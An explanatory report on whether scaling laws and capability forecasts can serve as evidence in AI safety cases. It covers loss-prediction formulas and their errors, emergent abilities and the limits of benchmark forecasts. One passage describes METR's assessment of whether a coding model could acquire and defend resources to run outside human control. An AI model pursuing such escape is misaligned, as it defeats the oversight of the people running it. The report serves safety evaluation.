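# Whether scaling laws and capability forecasts can serve as predictive models for AI safety assurance

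## What safety assurance needs from a prediction

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an artificial intelligence (AI) model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A capability forecast is any estimate of what AI models will be able to do at a later time, whether it comes from such a formula, a trend line or people's judgment. Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough, ideally before it goes into use. Companies and regulators now base part of that work on forecasts, since they have to plan safeguards for models that do not exist yet. Engineers in older fields also design things that do not exist yet, using predictive models, many of which they have checked against real failures, but it is much less clear whether the field of AI has anything comparable.

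### How developers build and measure a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, processes billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, these are mostly text that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers call the computing power "compute" and count it in single arithmetic operations. By late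 2025 the largest training runs had probably used more than 10^26 operations.

Pretraining loss measures how well the model has learned to do this. Take a text of N tokens that the model did not train on, and write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the average

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, while one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity. Loss is easy to measure and very precise, but it is an average over ordinary text, and a lower loss does not in itself cause harm.

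Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers train the model on selected examples and reward it for answers that people prefer and for correct answers to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and code. They may then add software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. According to the same assessment, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure.

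Safety assurance is concerned with capability, which is what a model can do on a stated kind of task when someone has prompted and equipped it properly. Evaluators usually estimate it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score can be too high if the model saw the questions in training or if the tasks are tidier than real work, and too low if the testers prompt the model badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

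### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. Engineers in sectors such as nuclear power, defence and car making have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their rise to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following design rules, and critics argued that rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, by contrast, the system counts as unsafe until the argument convinces a reviewer.

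Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all of this holds. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some critics think safety cases create false assurance. Still, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the most advanced AI systems already meet a basic definition of "safety-critical" in some uses, since their failure could kill people or destroy significant property. If so, it is reasonable to ask for the kind of argument that other safety-critical systems need.

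The simplest safety argument is that the system cannot do the harm in question. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, for instance, covers how to argue that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. This kind of argument appears to need no forecast, because an evaluator can test the model and report the result.

The sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch shows why testing is not enough. Its objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. After release, however, users will find better prompts and build better tools around the system, so a test on release day measures a weaker system than the one people will be using a year later. The sketch therefore includes a buffer for a year of such improvements and for a certain amount of further training, after which the developer must write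 a new safety case. The evidence for the buffer includes an extrapolation of past trends. If that extrapolation is too low, the system can become dangerous while the safety case is still in force, even if every test result in it was correct.

### Three things a safety case may have to predict

Most obviously, safety assurance needs to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, requires this kind of prediction. Companies that sign it define capability thresholds, meaning levels of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary (the Code's term is "systemic risk tiers"). They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest threshold any of their models has reached so far. The estimate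 can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it and state its assumptions. A company that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable has to take measures before it proceeds.

A safety case may also depend on what the best models will do by a given date. In late 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's next six months of development could produce an AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or one that can acquire and defend the resources it needs to run outside human control. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 350 minutes. METR then resampled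 its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and projected each one forward to April 2026, allowing for the chance that OpenAI had had similarly capable models in-house for some time. Of these projections, 97.5% stayed below 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either danger, and it relied heavily on this extrapolation in concluding that the risk was very low.

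Finally, safety assurance needs to predict how a finished model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. OpenAI checked the same coding model for disallowed content on a set of conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, but said it did not believe these tests reflected real-world risk for a model meant for coding. Even for a chat model, the failure rate on deliberately difficult conversations would not be the failure rate in ordinary ones. Developers also cannot anticipate, let alone test, every situation that could arise when millions of people can use an AI system as they like.

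### What a tested prediction looks like

Structural engineering illustrates what it takes to trust a prediction, and what happens without it. Concrete slabs with no vertical steel reinforcement can fail suddenly along a diagonal crack. For decades, the American building code used a formula from the early 1960s, based on a large database of tests, to predict the load at which this happens. The specimens in that database were on average about 34 centimetres deep, but builders now pour foundations several metres thick.

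A laboratory in Toronto built a strip of slab four metres thick and loaded it until it broke, at 685 kilonewtons. The 2014 version of the American formula gives 2,615 kilonewtons, while the Canadian code gives 675. The laboratory had invited engineers to predict the result before the test, and half of the 66 entries were too high by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5.

This comparison is called validation, which means checking a predictive model's output against independent real outcomes, for the use the model is meant for. The intended use matters because a model can be accurate within the range of the data behind it (interpolation) and wrong outside that range (extrapolation). The American formula was only about 7% too high for a companion strip 30 centimetres thick, which was within its range, but it failed badly for the four-metre strip, which was outside it. The Canadian rule also had to extrapolate,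 since the deepest earlier test was three metres. It succeeded because it rests on a theory of the failure itself, in which thicker slabs develop wider cracks and the rough faces of a wide crack grip each other less. AI has no equivalent theory of when a model will acquire a given ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers cannot reliably predict this.

The thick strip is one of a series of 20, which is enough to estimate the prediction's error. Measured strength averaged 1.08 times the Canadian prediction, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. From these figures an engineer could state a prediction interval, a range that should contain a future result with a given probability. A rough 95% interval here runs from 0.89 to 1.27 times the predicted strength. Coverage is the share of real outcomes that fall inside such an interval, and 19 of the 20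 strips do, which is 95%. This result is somewhat optimistic because the same 20 strips were used to set the interval, so a fair test would need new slabs.

A safety margin is the gap an engineer leaves between a predicted value and the level at which harm is expected, to allow for prediction errors. Loading every strip to three quarters of the strength predicted by the Canadian rule would have broken none of them, but loading them to half the strength predicted by the American formula would have broken three. Doubling the margin does not help much if the error grows with the size of the slab, as it did with the American formula, where the ratio of measured to predicted strength fell from 1.20 for the thinnest strip to 0.38 for the thickest.

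For AI, the margin is the distance between a predicted capability and a capability threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, people getting around safeguards, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, except that it must be appropriate to the risk. To account for historical accuracy properly, a company will need a record of past predictions and how they turned out.

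### The question and the four checks

The question is whether any method of predicting AI capabilities has a known record of errors that someone could use to work out how far to stay from a threshold. Those errors must come from predicting outcomes the method was not fitted to, under conditions like those ahead. A good fit is not enough, because it shows only that a curve passes close to the points used to draw it, and quite different curves can pass close to the same points.

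METR had published two trends for the time horizon, one doubling every seven months and a more recent one doubling every four. The result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell within the 95% range of both. Over the six months METR was considering, both trends stay well below the 20 hours it had judged safe, so the choice between them mattered little for its decision. The choice would have mattered a great deal over a year, because starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the slower trend reaches about 9 hours and the faster one about 22.

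Four checks follow from all this, and they apply to every method of prediction:

1. Is the predicted quantity the one that matters for harm? Pretraining loss is a long way from it. A time horizon on software tasks is closer, but METR observed that AI agents able to solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In that instance the benchmark overstated practical ability, which is the safer direction for an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It could also err in the other direction.

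2. Did anyone test the method on later data? The usual way is a backtest: fit the method only to data from before a cut-off date, then score it on what came after. Publishing a forecast and waiting is better still, but slow. When METR made its projection it had been publishing forward-looking ones for only about eight months.

3. Is the error known? This means an interval with a stated probability, and a count of how often such intervals contained the outcome. The error also has to be known in the region where the decision lies. For the American formula, an average over all 20 strips would have concealed how bad it was for thick ones.

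4. Does the prediction still hold when conditions change? For slabs the change was thickness. For AI it is more likely to be a regime change, a change in how developers build models that alters the relationship behind the prediction. METR made its conclusion conditional on there being no algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in compute, and said that it could not rule these out. Companies that sign the European Code likewise have to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Such a list is useful only if someone is watching for those conditions, and can recognise them before the new model is already in use.

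## Predicting pretraining loss from smaller training runs

Prediction should work best for pretraining loss, although loss is only distantly related to dangerous abilities. A developer can train dozens or hundreds of small models in the same way as the planned large model, measure their losses, fit a curve, and use it to predict the large model's loss before paying to train it.

### The formula and a worked example

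The most widely used curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained to test its recommendations:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable connection strengths) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from the small runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on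 fewer tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

- model term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Gopher, an earlier model with a similar compute budget, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99, which is higher than the predicted loss for the smaller model trained on more text.

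Most of the loss is a floor that more parameters and data cannot reduce, so percentage errors in predicted loss look smaller than they are. At Chinchilla's scale, ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and data, lowers the predicted loss by less than 4%. A 1% error in loss is therefore equivalent to an error in compute of a little under a factor of two.

### Two recipes that disagreed

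In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had already fitted such curves to models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each doubling of the parameters reduced loss by 5%, as long as data and compute were not the limit. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and found a power close to 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 29 times larger under the first rule and 10 times larger under the second.

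GPT-3 and several later models followed the first rule. Chinchilla followed the second and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla's compute was about 190 times the largest budget in one of the three analyses behind the second rule, so the rule held over a long extrapolation. The result is weaker evidence for the formula itself, because a model can beat Gopher without a loss of exactly 1.94.

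In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated why the two teams disagreed. They reproduced the older result and then removed the differences one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one dataset of web text, they began with an exponent of 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73.) Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered their exponent to 0.71. The warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the size of each adjustment gradually rises, had been so long that small models used up their compute budgets before it ended. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the batch size and other training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

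Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected the learning rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the model later in training, but correcting it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces much of the gap to small models. In its simulation of 20 small models using the Chinchilla formula, counting parameters the older way gave an exponent close to 0.73.

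All these mistakes affected small models most, so they changed the slope of the fitted curve, and the error from a wrong slope grows as the curve is extrapolated further. The mistakes did not show up in the quality of the fit. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, Porian and colleagues report 0.999 for the uncorrected law and 0.997 for the corrected one.

### Errors in the Chinchilla constants

The newer law also had faults. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data behind it by reading the position and colour of each point in a published graph, and refitted the formula to 240 of those points. The loss predictions below use the original and refitted constants.

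| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss, ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Part of the discrepancy came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged errors instead of summing them and so stopped before finding the best fit. The original team confirmed this.

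The early stop also made the confidence interval far too narrow. The 2022 paper reports that the exponent for the best model size lies between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the 2022 team probably had fewer than 500. The interval Besiroglu and colleagues calculate is about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracts the data from the same graph and finds an interval more than 40 times wider, with a central estimate still about 0.5.

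Chinchilla's main recommendation was right, and the two sets of constants give predictions of Chinchilla's own loss that differ by only 2%. At a hundred times the compute, the gap doubles. The error in the interval matters more for a safety case, because someone would use the interval to set a margin, and the error went uncorrected for two years in one of the field's most influential papers.

### Forecasts of real large runs

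The best-known forecast of a frontier model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's loss on a set of internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. On the published graph, GPT-4's final loss lies on the fitted curve.

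This was a real forecast that extrapolated very far beyond the smaller training runs. But OpenAI gave no error figure or prediction interval, and it withheld the model's size, compute and training method. An outsider can't tell whether the forecast was off by 0.1% or 1%, or how many earlier forecasts had been wrong.

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, put on record a forecast of the final loss for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosted copy of the model's documentation, the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which relied on 300 times less compute than the run itself. This is an excellent result, but the model used only about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of late 2025.

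Forecasting went less well for another Marin run. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts frozen on 25 August 2026 with the next 14 measurements of the run's loss. Marin's official law, fitted to four smaller runs with the floor set at 1.5 rather than fitted, was off by 0.058 on average, or about 2.5%. A statistical model that had also seen the first 4% of the run was off by 0.022, and its 90% intervals contained all 14 outcomes. These losses were measured partway through training, so they are not directly comparable with Delphi's final loss. They also all come from one run, so they are closer to one test of the intervals than to 14. The run then crashed about 15% of the way through, and the forecast for its final loss, 2.03 with an interval from 1.85 to 2.46, is still untested. The final loss would be unlikely to fall outside such a wide interval.

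### How far a fit reaches

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) held back the largest training runs and predicted their loss from the rest, using models of up to 2 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicted well up to about 20 times the compute it was fitted on, but its predictions worsened quickly at 100 times and beyond. They saw the same decline in Hoffmann and colleagues' data.

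Their own formula treats training as a noisy descent on a simplified mathematical surface, and accounts for batch size as well as model size and the number of training steps. It predicted well at about 1,000 times the compute. Its error on the runs used for fitting was 2.8, against 0.8 for the Chinchilla formula (in units of their scoring rule), but on the held-out runs its error was 2.5, against 9.0. Choosing the formula that fit best would therefore have given worse predictions on the held-out runs.

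In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the Chinchilla formula. The formula adds a model-size term to a data term, so it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. This was false in two large sets of training runs. The formula was off by about 0.8% inside the range of the fit. On runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit, the average error was 2.5% in one set and 5.2% in the other. By the earlier conversion, 2.5% corresponds to roughly a factor of four in compute. When they fitted the formula only to the runs that used the least compute, the errors rose to 10% and 15%.

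Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power reduced all four of these errors to between 0.7% and 2.3%. However, one set had only seven far-off runs and the other had only three, and those three used only about ten times the compute of the largest run in the main grid.

Other recent papers report smaller errors. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports five predictions for particle physics models at up to 113 times the fitted compute, with a maximum error of 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96% for training data mixtures and model sizes that were not in the fit, up to 7 billion parameters. Errors below 1% are therefore achievable at a hundred times the fitted compute, but errors of 5% also occur at ten times, so forecasters cannot predict the size of the error from the extrapolation distance alone.

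### What the fit depends on

The floor greatly affects the prediction. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits a curve to the five smallest models in the open Pythia family, none above 1.4 billion parameters, and uses it to predict the loss of models with up to 12 billion. Without a floor, the prediction for the largest model is too low by 0.50. Adding a floor cuts the error on a word-prediction test from 22% to 5.9%. For a second version of the family, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, the error falls less, from 22% to 10.2%.

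Small models are so far above the floor that their losses reveal little about where it is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted separate curves to independent samples of runs, all with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. The team also compared two ways of arranging a model's layers. The fitted curves predicted that one arrangement would eventually win at large scale if each had its own floor, but that the other would stay ahead if they shared a floor. The long-range prediction therefore depended on an assumption that the small runs could not check. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, even an error band that widens with distance from the data is valid only if the floor and the shape of the curve are right.

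Tuning matters just as much. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings at each model size and kept the best. With 4 or 16 combinations they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise. It became accurate only with 256, when tested on a model about eight times larger than the largest in the fit. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, and the share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Too little tuning therefore tends to raise the measured loss of small models more than that of large ones, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast loss for a large model too low. This is the cautious direction if the concern is that the model will be more capable than expected. If the developer improves its settings after making the forecast, the forecast loss will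 instead be too high.

Predictions also depend on the range of run sizes used in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the line of best achievable losses curved slightly, so fitting the smallest runs gave different predictions from fitting the largest. They left the curvature to future work.

A scaling law applies only to the kind of text it was fitted on, as Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 528 models on six datasets and found that a simple formula converts the losses on one dataset into those on another. The conversions still worked at 20 times the compute used to fit them, and as few as eight runs on a new dataset were enough to adapt an existing law to it. Loss can therefore remain predictable when the data changes, but someone has to notice the change and do the new runs.

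### What is missing even in the best case

Conditions for prediction in AI are unlikely to be better than they are for pretraining loss. The small models share a recipe and a dataset with the large one, so ideally only scale differs. The loss is smooth because it is averaged over many tokens (160 million in Porian and colleagues' experiments). Researchers can also do hundreds of small runs.

No accepted theory yet predicts where a scaling law stops holding, whereas the Canadian rule for concrete slabs has a theory behind it. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a theory that would imply the scaling laws and explain their limits. They knew there were limits because two of their own equations contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 operations, where the predicted loss drops below what the amount of training data should allow. They estimated that this point could be off by a factor of ten either way.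 The largest runs of late 2025 used more than 100 times that much compute, but by then the Chinchilla work had replaced Kaplan and colleagues' training recipe for unrelated reasons. Li and Maddison offer a formula with more of a mechanism behind it, but their largest test run used less than a millionth of the compute of those frontier runs.

The error figures above also come almost entirely from academic and open projects, and from models far below the frontier. Frontier laboratories can check every loss forecast they make against the outcome, but none has published a full list with dates, intervals and misses. Outside reviewers therefore have no error rate for the models a safety case would cover.

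## Predicting particular abilities from smaller training runs

Safety assurance requires predicting a model's performance on downstream tasks (the tasks and benchmarks people use to judge it) rather than its pretraining loss. Most researchers who attempt this first predict the loss, because they can already do so with some success, and then use it to predict task performance.

### From compute to loss to score

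The usual method has two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law to small runs and predicts the large model's loss. The forecaster then fits a second curve, from loss to task score, using models that already exist, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used this formula for the second step:

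Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. When the loss is high, the error is close to its ceiling, ε, and it drops as the loss falls.

The team trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.7% from runs with about 1/300 of its compute. The second step needed bigger runs, with about 1/20 of that model's compute. The table shows the difference between the 6.9-billion-parameter model's predicted and true error rates, as a percentage of the true rate.

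| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (missing words) | OpenBook QA (science facts) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average of 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The average was very predictable but the individual benchmarks were not, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A safety case usually concerns one ability, so the last column is of little use there. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 benchmarks because a model with only 154 million parameters could score at least 10 points above chance on them. The average therefore leaves out abilities that small models lack.

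Even the forecast of the average depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When the team left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Without that model, they were extrapolating to about 280 times the compute instead of about 24 times. The loss forecast had still been good at 280 times.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) made better predictions for single tasks. It used a model ladder, which is a series of small models trained with the same recipe as the large one. It first predicted the loss on the task itself, instead of on general text, and then used that loss to predict accuracy. The average error was 3.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 points for one with 13 billion. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave errors of more than 30 points.

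Errors in the first step carry over into the second. If a score rises by 20 points while the loss falls by 0.1, a 1% error in a loss of 2.0 becomes a 4-point error in the score, before counting any error in the second curve. The ladders had this problem on two sets of school science questions, where the forecast loss was too high and the forecast accuracy therefore too low. For a dangerous capability, an error in that direction would understate the risk.

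The second curve also holds only for one mix of training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions and found that equal compute gave different scores on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning tasks. Published models with the same loss on benchmark text also differed in their scores. The team then weighted each token in the loss so that those relevant to an ability count for more. This reduced typical prediction errors on larger models to a few percentage points. But the method fits these weights to the benchmark scores of existing models, so some of those models must already have the ability to a measurable degree.

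### How steady progress can look like a jump

The two-step method works best if the score starts to change as soon as the loss does, but on many tasks it appears to start later. Part of the reason is that some tasks, such as a long calculation or a computer command, need many correct tokens in a row. If a task needs 20, and the model gets each one right with probability p, with independent mistakes, it completes the task with probability p^20, which stays near zero until p is high.

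| Probability of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Probability of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 81.8% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the pass rate barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has about a 31% chance of getting none right, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. Small errors in forecasting per-token accuracy also become larger errors in the predicted pass rate. If the forecast accuracy is 0.93 and the true accuracy is 0.95, the predicted pass rate is 23% instead of 36%.

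Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of basic arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, before scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

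Another of their examples shows how a flat trend can mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's basic design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model, scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute. In 2020, both the flat trend and a plausible explanation for it would have supported the view that models of this type could not do the task.

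Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model puts the most probability on the correct option.

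They then rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting wrong digits, and the jumps turned into steady improvement. With many more test questions, exact-match scores were above chance even for the smallest models and rose as predicted. They also produced jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that some emergent abilities may be real.

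### Jumps that remain under softer scores

Later experiments suggest that some are. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training on 12 benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the size of the model. For the two exam benchmarks, they also measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous score, and the threshold remained.

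Multiple-choice scores pose their own forecasting problem because they depend on the probability that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose that, as models grow, the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 10% while that of one wrong answer rises from 1% to 12%. The smaller model gets the question right and the larger one gets it wrong. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

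Whether a model acquires an ability may also depend partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to do addition with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made in training). On sums longer than those in the training data, the models' results fell into separate clusters, even when scored on a continuous scale. If large models behave the same way, the best possible forecast is the probability that a given run will acquire the ability.

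Based on the mirage argument, evaluators making a safety forecast can use more test questions and score partial progress, which may reveal a coming ability that a pass/fail test would miss. But harm often requires complete success. An attack program that is 90% correct may do nothing, so a forecast of partial progress does not establish when such programs will start to work.

To convert the soft score back to a pass rate, the forecaster needs to know how errors combine. The simple conversion in the table rarely fits real tasks, since they often have many correct solutions and a model may correct its own mistakes. Wei and colleagues had also examined a softer measure, the loss on the correct answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, this loss was already improving while scores were still near chance, but that did not let them predict where scores would start to rise sharply.

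### Tasks that follow no simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 benchmarks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen 17, and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed a simple formula linking loss to score. On the rest, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

None of these models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so 39% is not an estimate for frontier models. Some of the flat trends may come from tasks so hard that every model scored at chance. But safety forecasts often have to start from chance-level results, because current models lack the abilities of most concern.

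Small changes in setup also altered the trends. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when the team measured loss on web text, but the C4 models looked much better when the team measured loss on code. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

The team then compared its results on ten benchmarks with those of a second project, and three of the benchmarks showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which had used more answer options per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer therefore can't safely rely on a curve from someone else's experiments, even for the same benchmark.

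When scores fall as models are scaled up, this is called inverse scaling. It can occur when a wrong answer looks more natural than the right one, so that a better predictor of text chooses it more often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task called hindsight neglect, in which the model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the examples shown to the model, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, so a model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes answers incorrectly.

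Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. It had not registered a forecast for the task, so this was not strictly a failed forecast, but anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already reported such reversals. A declining score on a dangerous capability across small models would look reassuring, but a safety case should give it little weight.

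### Forecasts of coding and mathematics scores

OpenAI did register a forecast for HumanEval, a benchmark on which models write short Python functions, before GPT-4's training was complete. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k),

where C is compute, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups, according to how smaller models had done on them. GPT-4's result for the third-easiest group was very close to the forecast. OpenAI described the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

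A thousandfold extrapolation of a practical skill is impressive, but the formula works only if the smaller models solve each problem at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore excludes problems that small models never solve, which might well include a dangerous capability. The average logarithm also doesn't measure the share of problems solved. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%, although the model succeeds on 45.5% of its attempts. As with the loss forecast, OpenAI published no error figures or intervals.

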